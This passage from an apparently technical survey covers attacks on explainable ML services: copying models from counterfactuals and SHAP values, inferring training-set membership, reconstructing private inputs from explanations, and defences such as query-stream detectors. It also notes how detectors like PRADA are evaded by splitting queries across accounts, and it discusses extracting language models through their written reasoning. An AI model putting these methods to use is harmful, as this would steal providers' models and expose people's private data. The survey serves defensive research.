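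*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) corrects this by sending the counterfactual back as a new query. In the example, the service must then find the refused point nearest to $(2.32, 4.76)$. If it overshoots by the same amount in the opposite direction, it returns $(2.08, 4.44)$, which scores 24. The midpoint of the two counterfactuals, $(2.2, 4.6)$, is exactly on the boundary, and the difference between them, $(0.24, 0.32)$, is again parallel to the weights. Two requests therefore reveal the linear model even if the attacker doesn't know the size of the overshoot.

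Wang and colleagues have no such proof for neural networks, so they trained copies on these pairs. They used two artificial data sets and three real ones, on credit, home-equity loans and house prices, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With few queries, DualCF's copies had higher fidelity on all five data sets than copies trained on one-sided counterfactuals or on labels alone. The differences shrank with more queries, because enough ordinary labels also reveal the boundary. DualCF makes two requests for each starting record, so a fair comparison has to give the one-sided attack twice as many records.

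DualCF also needs the service to explain both approvals and refusals. A lender that gives counterfactuals only to people it turns down would not tell approved applicants which changes would lead to a refusal.

### Exact copies of decision trees

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its boundaries are parallel to the axes. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses this property to copy a tree exactly.

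In the paper's example, both features run from 0 to 1. The attacker queries the centre, $(0.5, 0.5)$, and receives the counterfactual $(0.5, 0.4)$. Only the second feature changed, so the tree must have a threshold at 0.4 on that feature. The attacker splits the square there and repeats the process in each part. In the upper part, the next counterfactual reveals a threshold at 0.7 on the first feature. When a region contains no counterfactual, every point in it has the same label, so the attacker stops searching it. Random forests and other combinations of trees also have boundaries made of thresholds on single features, so the same method copies them.

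The attacker can stop at any time and still have a usable tree, but a complete copy can take many queries. Three thresholds on each of two features can divide the space into 16 regions, and copying the tree then takes up to 31 queries. With ten such features, the maximum is about 2.1 million. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method that repeatedly divides the space in this way can have a better worst-case guarantee.

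In experiments, the attack often needed far fewer queries than in its worst case. Oksuz and colleagues report that it frequently needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older attack that uses an identifier for the tree's final branch instead of counterfactuals. But the newer attack assumes that the service will search for the nearest counterfactual inside any region the attacker names. A public loan service would offer something like this only if it let applicants set ranges for their own features, such as an income between 30,000 and 35,000.

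### Copying from feature importance

SHAP values can reveal a linear model almost as quickly as gradients. In the earlier credit example, an applicant with an income of £40,000 has a SHAP value of 5 for income. An applicant with an income of £50,000 would have a value of 10. Dividing the difference in SHAP values, 5, by the difference in income, 10 thousand pounds, gives the weight, 0.5. Either applicant's value then gives the average income, £30,000. Two explanations reveal the weight and average of every feature that differs between the two applicants, provided the features are independent and the SHAP values are exact.

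AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz and others, uses feature importance less directly so that it can handle more kinds of model. The service returns a label with a LIME or SHAP explanation. The attacker uses the most important features and the local boundary to choose the next queries, then trains a copy on the replies. Oksuz and others report that AUTOLYCUS closely copied a logistic regression model of breast-cancer data with 100 queries. It also copied other simple models well, but complicated trees required more starting records, and more varied ones.

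The attack failed on images, where LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels gave it too little information, probably because one pixel rarely matters much. Brightening the most important pixel of a photograph usually doesn't change the label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the reply. With a loan model, raising an applicant's income makes a good next query because it can change the decision.

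Image explanations are still useful to an attacker who trains the copy on them. Oksuz and colleagues describe DTMEA, an attack by Yan and others in which the copy learns to reproduce the target's attribution map as well as its prediction. This copy was more accurate than one trained only on predictions, by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues consider this one of the cleaner measurements of how much explanations add, since the two versions share the same design. The gain on CIFAR-10 is substantial, but it falls far short of the hundredfold saving in queries for small networks with raw gradients. A later attack from the same group kept part of the advantage by deriving explanations without the target's interface.

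### Attacking the original through the copy

A copy gives an attacker a source model that has learned from the target itself. The attacker has full access to the copy, so they can run PGD and even ADV² on it without querying the service during the search. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, list attacks developed on a copy among the dangers of extraction. For example, attackers could use a copied driving model to design altered traffic signs.

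If the copy is exact, the second step needs no experiment. An attacker who has recovered $3x_1 + 4x_2 \ge 25$ can calculate the smallest successful change for any applicant, and that change will work on the lender's model. The same is true of an exactly copied tree, so results showing that these models can be extracted exactly also show that they can be evaded.

A copied neural network only approximates the target, and high fidelity doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples will transfer. On Default Credit, a model that always gives the same answer agrees with the target on 89% of customers, but an attacker can't use it to plan an attack because no change to an application changes its answer. High fidelity on ordinary records is also weak evidence that a copy matches the target on inputs slightly outside the range of real data, where adversarial perturbations tend to lead. A copy trained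 to match gradients may be a better source model than its fidelity suggests, since PGD follows gradients.

No one seems to have measured the full attack on neural networks, in which an attacker uses explanations to copy a model and then transfers adversarial examples from the copy to the target. Oksuz and colleagues compare 13 extraction studies that use explanations. The studies measure accuracy, agreement, query counts and the similarity of explanations, but the comparison includes no success rate for transferred adversarial examples.

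Such an experiment would give three attackers the same number of queries. One would copy the target with explanations, another would copy it without them, and the third would take a public model as its source and use its queries directly for the attack. The third attacker matters because Lord and colleagues found that a public model can be a very good source.

Even if attacks built on the copy always transfer to the target, copying saves queries only if the attacker targets enough images. QuScore averages about 150 queries per image, so a copy that takes 2.5 million queries would save queries only after about 17,000 images. Compared with GenAttack, which takes a median of 11,081 queries, the copy would save queries after about 230 images. Copying a small network from ten gradients saves queries from the first image.

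### Written reasoning as training data

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some services show users this reasoning in full, while others summarise or hide it. Users can read the reasoning as an explanation, but a competitor can also use it as training data, because a model trained to imitate it can learn the steps along with the answer. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is extraction when the original model's owner hasn't agreed to it.

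If a model is asked for $17 \times 24$, the steps "$17 \times 20 = 340$, $17 \times 4 = 68$, and $340 + 68 = 408$" show an imitator a method that also works for other numbers, which the answer 408 alone does not. Written reasoning is most similar to the attribution maps in DTMEA, since both give the copy something to reproduce besides the final output.

Imitators can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues cite research that matched the performance of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with few resources, and later work that reduced the resources needed by choosing better prompts. GPT-3.5 did not produce separate reasoning for the imitators to collect. To find out what visible reasoning adds, researchers would have to train two imitators for the same amount on the same questions, one on the model's reasoning and answers and the other on its answers alone.

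Written reasoning resembles an attribution map only in part. A gradient map is calculated from the model and the input by a fixed rule, so it gives the model's slope correctly even when it misleads the reader. The model generates written reasoning as output, like the answer itself, and nothing guarantees that this reasoning names what influenced the answer. If the text attributes a loan refusal to low income, the only way to check is to change the income and query the model again. Written reasoning also contains no slopes or points on a decision boundary, so none of the exact recovery methods apply to it.

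Reasoning steps that lead to correct answers are good training material for an imitator even if they are unfaithful, meaning that the original model didn't rely on them. Faithfulness matters much more to the user, who may be deciding whether to trust the answer.

A summary removes some of the information an imitator would learn from, much as SmoothGrad removes detail from a gradient. This may not be enough protection. SmoothGrad crippled MEGEX on CIFAR-10 but made practically no difference to the attack by Milli and colleagues, and the protection a summary gives will likewise depend on how the imitator uses it.

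## Recovering private data from explanations

Some attackers want information about people rather than a wrong label or a copy of the model. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether the model's training data included it. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with diabetes, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person has diabetes. In inversion, the attacker has an explanation and tries to reconstruct the input it explains. The victim may be a customer who used the service once and whose record was never in the training data.

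Average accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference, because an attack that fails on most people can still be dangerous to a few. Suppose an attacker has the records of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attack confidently picks out 50 members, wrongly includes one non-member, and guesses at random on the rest. Its overall accuracy is only 51%, but 50 of its 51 confident answers are right. Recent studies therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack finds) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). This attack has a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would find only 0.1% of members.

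### The spread of attribution values

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, look at how widely the values in a gradient explanation $\phi$ vary:

$$\text{Var}(\phi) = \sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2$$

where $\bar\phi$ is their average. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. The model is then more certain about members, and changing one of their features affects its output less. The attacker guesses "member" when the spread is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains shadow models on similar data, where they know who the members are.

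For a logistic model with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, the gradient of the predicted probability $p$ with respect to the input is $p(1-p)\,w$. For a non-member with $p = 0.6$, the gradient is $(0.48, -0.24, 0.12)$, and the sum of squared deviations from its mean is 0.26. For a member with $p = 0.99$, all three values are about 24 times smaller, and the sum is 0.0004.

In this example the spread depends only on $p$, so an attacker who sees the probability gains nothing from the explanation. Shokri and colleagues found much the same in their experiments, where combining explanations with predictions or the model's loss did no better than using the strongest of these sources alone. The explanation helps an attacker most when the service otherwise returns only a label.

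The attack worked on shopping histories with 600 features and Texas hospital stays with 6,170. The models trained on them had overfitted, with 100% and 98% accuracy on training records but only 75% and 52% on new ones. On Adult Income and a set of diabetic patients, which have far fewer features, the models did about as well on new records as on old ones, and no attack did better than guessing. The attack also failed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although those models had overfitted heavily, because the spread varies so much from one photograph to the next. With SmoothGrad maps, it did no better than guessing on any of the data.

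A later test on images gave equally weak results at a low false-positive rate. In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained an attack on both the loss and the attribution map. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 0.1 to 0.6% of training-set members, while a similar attack without maps identified 0.1 to 0.5%. A classifier given only the maps performed at chance on all four image datasets.

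*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) refines the method with a likelihood-ratio test to estimate whether a record's spread is more typical of members or non-members. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the refined attack was much more successful at low false-positive rates than earlier explanation-based attacks.

A service may explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most, which reveals members of the training set without any statistical inference. Shokri and colleagues used such replies to reconstruct almost all of the training set when the data had many features. Unusual records influence the model more, so people in minority groups were at higher risk.

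### Distance to a counterfactual

If training pushes the decision boundary away from members of the training set, their counterfactuals should also be further from them. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) uses this distance to infer who was in the training set, with one counterfactual per person. The simplest version of the attack labels a person a member if their counterfactual is more than a fixed distance away.

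A second version of the attack accounts for people who would be far from the decision boundary even if their records weren't in the training data. The attacker trains shadow models without the person's record, generates a counterfactual for the person from each model, and fits a log-normal distribution to the distances. Suppose the median distance is 2 and the logarithms of the distances have a standard deviation of 0.25. Only 1% of distances should then exceed about 3.6. If the real service returns a counterfactual at distance 4, the attacker flags the person as a member of the training set.

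Pawelczyk and colleagues tried three ways of generating counterfactuals on neural networks. One of them found no counterfactuals for the diabetes data. The table gives the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would also give a true-positive rate of 1%.

| Data | Fixed distance | Compared with shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.97–1.57% | 0.95–1.58% |
| Home-equity loans | 0.16–1.76% | 1.35–5.13% |
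| Diabetes patients | 0.83–0.93% | 1.13–1.59% |

Most of these results are close to chance. The two clear exceptions, 3.72% and 5.13%, are both for home-equity loans, but they use different methods of generating counterfactuals. The higher one contradicts the theory behind the attack, because Pawelczyk and colleagues got it by reversing the test and flagging people whose counterfactuals were unusually *close*. That method uses a generative model, and such models tend to produce outputs near their training records. An attacker could discover the reversal by testing on shadow models, but the result is stronger evidence of a leak from the counterfactual generator than from the classifier's boundary.

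The real data sets had fewer than 50 features. On artificial data with thousands of features, the attack using shadow models did better than attacks given the true label and the model's loss. Counterfactuals may therefore be riskier for detailed records than for a short loan application. Oksuz and colleagues also cite an attack on brain-wave recordings whose accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when the attacker received counterfactuals. These figures are averages, so they don't show how many people the attack identified with confidence.

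### How far confidence falls

Liu and colleagues use the map to decide which pixels to alter, then measure how the classifier's confidence changes. They expected confidence to fall more for members, because the model relies more heavily on the main features of images it has trained on. Suppose the classifier is 99.5% confident about two photographs of cats, so the attacker can't tell from the scores which one was in the training set. After the attacker alters the most important tenth of each photograph, confidence might fall to 60% for the member and 75% for the non-member.

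The attacker first trains a shadow model. For each image, the attacker alters a growing share of the pixels, starting with the most important in one run and the least important in another. The attacker replaces each altered pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, since a black patch would itself confuse the classifier. The attacker then uses a statistical test to select the confidence drops that best separate the shadow model's members from its non-members. Finally, the attacker trains a small neural network to recognise members from these drops, the loss and the image's class, and applies it to the target model.

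To see how much the explanations contributed, Liu and colleagues also ran the attack without them, altering patches of similar pixels instead. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with ResNet-18 as the target model. CINIC-10 is a larger data set related to CIFAR-10, and GTSRB contains traffic signs. The basic attacks in the table query the model once per image and use neither a large extra data set nor hundreds of shadow models.

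| Images | Best basic attack, outputs only | Liu and colleagues, no explanations | Liu and colleagues, seven explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

The main result is a nearly tenfold increase over the basic attacks on CIFAR-100, from 0.5% to 5.0%, using Grad-CAM, a version of CAM that takes its weights from gradients. But the attack reaches 3.9% without explanations, so about three quarters of the increase comes from its other parts, such as querying each image many times. On CINIC-10, by contrast, the whole increase depends on the explanations. The traffic-sign results are too noisy to interpret, because the test had only 1,500 non-members and a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows one or two false alarms.

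The ablation isn't a perfect control, since it removes the map and also replaces single pixels with patches. But another test had a similar result. With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, choosing pixels at random lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.4%.

When Liu and colleagues used explanations from shadow models instead of the target model, the attack found 2.2 to 3.7% of members on CIFAR-100, fewer than the 3.9% it found without explanations. This suggests that the attacker needs the target's own maps. A service could withhold Grad-CAM maps, but an attacker could still run LIME on the scores it returns.

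These classifiers had also overfitted. The one for CIFAR-100 was 100% accurate on its training images and 45% accurate on new ones. An attacker with more data or computing power can do well without any explanation. An existing attack that uses a large extra set of images found 5.8% of members on CIFAR-100, and adding the explanation-guided features raised this to about 16%. Another, which trains 256 shadow models, found 7.2% of members on CIFAR-10, and adding such features raised this only to 8.3%.

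*DeepLeak* (2026) covers 15 explanation methods and, according to Oksuz and colleagues, reports up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier explanation-based attacks. This figure compares attacks that all use explanations, so it doesn't measure how much leakage the explanations add.

### Working back from a Shapley value

Inversion is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, with independent features. To compute $v(S)$, the explainer uses the true values of the features in $S$ and the averages of the rest. Adding feature $i$ to any set changes only that feature's term, from $w_i E[x_i]$ to $w_i x_i$. Every difference in the Shapley sum is therefore the same, and so is their average:

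$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i]) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_i = E[x_i] + \frac{\phi_i}{w_i}$$

Suppose a medical model gives age a weight of 0.5, the average age is 40, and a patient's leaked report shows a Shapley value of 5 for age. The patient is then $40 + 5/0.5 = 50$ years old. An attacker who doesn't know the weight or the average can work out both from the explanations of two made-up patients, using the same method as for copying a linear model.

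Oksuz and colleagues describe a result by Toma and Kikuchi showing that, for linear regression with exact Shapley values, the attacker recovers the private input without error. Real reports contain approximations, and the resulting error depends on the size of the weight. If the service rounds values to the nearest whole number, the attacker's estimate of the patient's age could be off by one year with a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0.01, it could be off by 50 years, so the attacker would learn almost nothing about the patient's age.

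### Shapley reports from commercial services

In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) extend inversion to neural networks, support-vector machines and combinations of decision trees. They deployed their own models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and ran IBM's explanation software locally, so they tested commercial explanation tools but did not attack another company's live product.

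In the first attack, the attacker has records similar to the victim's, sends them to the service, and collects the Shapley values. The attacker then trains a network to reconstruct inputs from their explanations. With 100 queries, the network's estimates were off by an average of 10% of a feature's range.

The second attacker has no such data and sends random inputs. For each feature, the attacker finds the random inputs whose Shapley values are closest to the victim's and averages their feature values. If these values are too far apart, the attacker skips that feature. The attack works when the model behaves roughly like a sum of separate functions, one per feature. With 100 queries, the attacker recovered between 28% and 95% of the features, depending on the model and data, with an average error of about 14%.

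As in the linear case, important features were easier to recover. On artificial data with three informative features, the first attacker's error was about 0.05 for those three and 0.13 for the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tree-based models were generally harder to invert than neural networks.

Luo and colleagues compare the first attacker with someone who guesses by drawing a random record from the same population. On Adult Income, the attacker's average error was 0.077 and the guesser's was 0.193. This baseline is weak, because always guessing each feature's median would do at least as well and could halve the guesser's error to about 0.097. The attacker would still be more accurate, though perhaps by a much smaller margin.

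In the same comparison, the attack did hardly better than the random guess against LIME, with an error of 0.188. However, Toma and Kikuchi describe LIME as vulnerable to a similar attack in a 2024 talk, so this result may depend on the model or on how the attacker inverts the explanation.

The victim in this work is a customer whose explanation report the attacker has obtained. Luo and colleagues suggest this could happen when a company sends reports to an outside firm for analysis, or when a customer posts one online. Sometimes no attack is needed, because reports from IBM's demonstration and the SHAP library show the private features beside their Shapley values. A guarantee that protects training records, such as differential privacy in training, doesn't cover this customer.

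### Hidden attributes and photographs

An attacker may try to infer an attribute that was never in the record. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Duddu and Boutet, who inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model's owner had removed those attributes from both the training data and the inputs. Other features can correlate with race or sex, and the explanation shows how the model used them. In these tests, attacks using only explanations worked better than attacks using only predictions.

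In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues study attacks on a classifier that labels the emotion in face images. The attacker trains a second network to reconstruct the face from what the classifier returns. Emotion scores alone reveal little about whose face it is, but an attribution map also shows where the important features are. Reconstructions improved when the attacker had the map, and improved further when the attacker's network preserved the map's two-dimensional layout. Giving the attacker separate CAMs for several emotions increased the risk again. A close pixel match can come mostly from the background, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend also testing whether the reconstruction identifies the person.

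Zhao and colleagues also attack classifiers that return no explanation. Their network predicts an explanation map from the emotion scores, then uses both to reconstruct the face, which can improve the result. Because the predicted map is computed from the scores, it adds no information about that particular face. The improvement must come from what the network learned about faces and maps in general, so hiding the real map would not remove it.

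## Defences and what each one covers

A provider can defend an interpretable deep learning system (IDLS) by retraining or adding explainers, altering explanations before releasing them, monitoring queries, or hardening the classifier. Most defences address one kind of attack, and a few may make another kind easier.

### Training the explainer to react

Zhang and colleagues use their own attack, ADV², to train the explainer, a method they call adversarial interpretation distillation (AID). For each training image $x$, they run ADV² to get an altered image $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and then train the explainer $g$ to minimise

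$$\ell_{\text{map}}(x) - \|g(x) - g(\mathcal{A}(x))\|_1$$

AID trains the explainer on a loss with two terms. The first is the explainer's ordinary training loss, and the second lowers the total as the maps for the original and altered images grow more different. Suppose the original image's map has four cells, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If the altered image's map is (0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the distance between them is 0.2 and the loss falls by 0.2. If it is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), the loss falls by 1.6. This training makes the explainer more sensitive to tampering, so that a wrong label no longer comes with a normal-looking map.

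The test of AID used RTS, which is itself a trained network. ADV² produced maps close to the originals on ordinary RTS, but its maps on the AID version were easy to tell from the originals. The two versions behaved almost identically on unaltered photographs. The AID version also reacted much more strongly to random noise that made the classifier mislabel images.

The test compared each altered map with the original, but a user sees only the altered one and would notice the attack only if that map looked odd by itself. RTS also doesn't use the classifier after training, so the AID version has probably learned to recognise traces that ADV² leaves in an image. A different attack might leave different traces. AID doesn't apply directly to GRAD or CAM, which have no parameters separate from the classifier's. A more sensitive explainer may also help an attack like AttaXAI, whose goal is to change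 the map and keep the label.

### Showing several maps at once

An ensemble of explainers gives the user several maps of the same prediction. This defence relies on Zhang and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer poorly from one explainer to another. CAM was a partial exception, so the defence depends on which explainers are combined.

An attacker who knows the ensemble can add every explainer to the loss:

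$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)}\ \Bigl[-\log f_{c_t}(x) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\|g_k(x;f) - m_k\|_2^2\Bigr]$$

The images in that experiment were made to preserve only one map, so the low transfer reflects only incidental effects on the others. It doesn't show whether an attack on the whole ensemble would work. Zhang and colleagues raised the possibility of such an attack but left it to later work. Until someone tests it, an ensemble is best seen as protection against attackers who don't know which explainers it contains.

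Combining the maps is also difficult. Explainers often disagree about unaltered images, so treating any disagreement as a sign of attack would cause frequent false alarms. Each extra map gives an attacker more information. In *SoK*, Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing all of a service's outputs together, because an attacker can combine them.

### Clipping, masking and noise

A provider can also remove information from an explanation before releasing it. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues do this to prevent membership inference. For explainers without adjustable settings, such as the plain gradient map, they clip extreme attributions, set weak ones to zero and add Gaussian noise. For explainers with settings, such as LIME, they search for settings that leak less.

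Suppose the attributions are (0.9, 0.3, 0.02, −0.4). Clipping them to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.02, −0.4). The published pseudocode then sets every value below a threshold to zero. A threshold of 0.05 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0), which deletes the strong evidence against the class along with the weak evidence for it. A rule based on absolute values would keep the −0.4. Adding noise then hides small differences between the maps of members and non-members.

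Ben Hmida and colleagues measured the share of members that an attacker could identify from explanations alone, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They compared their method with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of each record on the model. These are some of their results:

| Explainer | Images | No defence | Altered explanation or settings | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
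| Gradient map | CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-100 | 16.4% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Integrated gradients | Traffic signs | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| SHAP | Traffic signs | 28.8% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| LIME | Traffic signs | 21.5% | 0.1% | 18.5% |

They report that their method cut leakage by 46.5 to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. The reduction looks substantial, but they chose the settings that minimised the success of one particular attack, and another attack might do better. The conditions of that attack favoured the attacker, who held part of the target's training set.

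The utility figure is much less convincing. It averages only the eight of 45 results in which utility fell, and the largest single loss was 8.4%. More importantly, "utility" here means stability, or how little the map changes when the image changes slightly, so a blank map would score perfectly. On the traffic signs, adding noise to the gradient map without clipping or masking improved its utility score by 88%. The results therefore don't show whether the altered maps still describe the classifier correctly.

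If a service draws fresh noise for every request, an attacker can ask for the same explanation many times and average the answers. With 100 requests, this cuts the noise to a tenth. Oksuz and colleagues point out that tests of such defences often assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. A service could return the same noisy map each time for the same input, but a slightly different input would still draw new noise.

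Adding noise to the explanation maps had almost no effect in one test of model extraction. Oksuz and colleagues describe DMEAE, an attack by Yan and others that trains a copy of the target model on its predictions and explanation maps, without any real images. A one-step perturbation of the maps changed the copy's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

The results may differ because membership inference relies on small numerical differences between maps, which noise can hide, while a copied model is trained on so many maps that the errors partly cancel out. But the two defences also used different perturbations, and only DeepLeak tuned its perturbations against the attack. If DMEAE learned mostly from the predictions, damaging the maps couldn't have had much effect.

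Protecting only the predictions doesn't work. MemGuard alters a classifier's scores to confuse membership inference but leaves the explanations unchanged. Oksuz and colleagues report that when Liu and colleagues tested their attack against MemGuard, the attack still ranked a random member of the training set above a random non-member 87 to 89% of the time.

### What differential privacy guarantees

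Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a procedure produces. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Let $S$ be the outcomes that lead an attacker to call this record a member. If $D$ contains the record and $D'$ doesn't, the inequality becomes

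$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can find at most about 0.27% of members. The DP-SGD models in the DeepLeak comparison used $\varepsilon$ between 8 and 10. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula gives an upper bound of about 298%, which is no useful limit. The 18.5% leakage from LIME is therefore compatible with the guarantee. Limiting the attacker to 1% of members would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.3 or less. Even the weak settings reduced the models' utility by 2.5 to 10%, and stronger ones would usually reduce it more.

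The guarantee also covers any explanation computed only from the private model, including one that an attacker derives without the explanation interface. It doesn't cover other private data that the explainer uses, such as the background records SHAP needs for its averages. Oksuz and colleagues describe a separate mechanism by Patel and others that protects data used to build a local explanation. They also note that privacy protection can make explanations worse. Liu and colleagues found that DP-SGD could badly damage both explanation quality and classification, and Pawelczyk and colleagues note that private training can move the decision boundary and make counterfactual advice harder to act on.

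Another option is to make the counterfactual generator private. In experiments by Ezzeddine and others, copies trained with private counterfactuals agreed with the target little more than copies trained without counterfactuals, and the private counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness. This defence helps only against copying from counterfactuals, so an attacker can still copy the model from its predictions.

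Private training also doesn't protect a customer whose record was never in the training data. In the earlier medical example, where age has a weight of 0.5, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the SHAP value for age makes the attacker's estimate of the patient's age uncertain by about 2 years. To make it uncertain by 10 years, the noise would need a standard deviation of 5, as large as the SHAP value itself. The noisy value would then show the wrong direction for the age effect about 16% of the time.

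Ordinary access controls are more promising for leaked reports. Oksuz and colleagues recommend authentication, encryption, audit logs and limits on how long a service keeps each report. These measures can't protect a customer who posts a report online.

### Watching the query stream

*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for model extraction that looks at how a client's queries relate to each other. For each new query, it records the distance to the nearest stored query with the same predicted label. Distances between natural queries tend to follow a bell curve, whereas an attacker who generates queries by taking fixed steps produces a spike at the step size. PRADA measures this with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic

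$$W = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i a_i\, d_{(i)}\bigr)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

where $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in ascending order and $a_i$ are constants based on what a bell curve would produce. $W$ is close to 1 for a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold.

On handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, the threshold needed to catch all four attacks caused many false alarms when the queries were successive photographs of the same sign, like those a camera in an approaching car would take. *PRADA* also estimates that an attacker who knows the method would need three to ten times as many additional queries to avoid detection.

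PRADA starts testing a client's queries only after the client has sent about 100. Attackers who receive gradients or exact counterfactuals can copy some simple models with far fewer queries, so PRADA would never check those attackers' queries. It also examines each client separately, so an attacker can defeat it by spreading a longer attack over enough accounts.

*D-ADD* (2025) describes PRADA as unsuitable for more general copying attacks, including DFME, the attack that MEGEX speeds up with explanations. It also notes that altering the scores without changing the top label gives almost no protection against attackers who use only that label.

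*Blacklight* (2020) is designed to detect attackers searching for adversarial examples, who usually send many slightly different versions of one image. It turns random samples of each image into hashes, short codes that it can look up quickly, and flags a query that shares too many hashes with an earlier one. It pools the queries of all clients, so switching accounts is less effective against it than against PRADA.

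Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), by Li and colleagues, examines whole groups of similar queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, then adds up the similarities within each linked group. If every link has a similarity of 0.9, an attack of 200 linked queries scores about 179, while a group of five scores 3.6. Most ordinary queries have no links and score zero. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a neural network then examines their structure to remove false alarms.

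Li and colleagues compared QPA with Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA, using six attacks and four image collections.

| | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection coverage | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Average queries before detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| False alarms on video frames | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| Success of attacks that adapt to the detector's rejections | 78% | 88% | 4% |

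QPA is slower to react but much harder to evade. It also copes better with honest users who send near-identical images, such as successive frames from a video.

QPA would have very few QuScore queries to analyse, because QuScore takes a median of five and QPA's neural network examines only groups of more than 15. Li and colleagues also found that very short attacks were hard to detect. Attacks that adapted to QPA had their highest success rates, 18% and 20%, on CIFAR-10, because some finished within ten queries.

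Blacklight and PIHA might react sooner, since they caught some attacks at the second query. But no similarity-based detector can recognise the first version of an image it receives, and an attack image that transfers well, as many of QuScore's do, needs only one query.

AttaXAI should be much easier to detect, because it sends thousands of slightly different versions of one photograph. eXIAA mostly sends different photographs of the same class, so it would probably look like ordinary use. An attacker who reads a stolen explanation may send no suspicious queries.

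### Hardening the classifier and certifying the map

Adversarial training makes it harder to change the label. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, GreedyPixel and the CLIP-based attack succeeded far less often against adversarially trained networks than against ordinary ones. The main drawback is the extra computation, since the defender has to attack the training images repeatedly. With ten PGD steps, each round of training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Adversarial training also affects the quality of the maps, but it isn't designed to stop an attacker from copying the model, recovering private data, or changing a map while keeping the label.

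Other training methods penalise unstable gradient maps. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) lists several, along with work that makes the sampling in LIME and SHAP more robust. These methods can help in experiments, but they don't guarantee that a stronger attack will fail.

Anani and colleagues provide such a guarantee for individual pixels. They add Gaussian noise to 100 copies of an image, explain each copy, and mark whether each pixel is in the top $K$% of the map. If a pixel gets the same mark in a large enough share of the copies, the method certifies it. Otherwise it abstains, and the user sees a grey pixel.

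The guarantee works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If a pixel is in the top group with probability $p$, and the attacker moves the image by a total (Euclidean) distance $r$, the new probability is at least

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. Anani and colleagues use $\sigma = 0.15$ and require $p$ to be above 0.75. A change of 0.05 then leaves the probability at 63% or more. A change of 0.10 leaves it at about 50%, where the majority could flip, so the certified radius is

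$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.10$$

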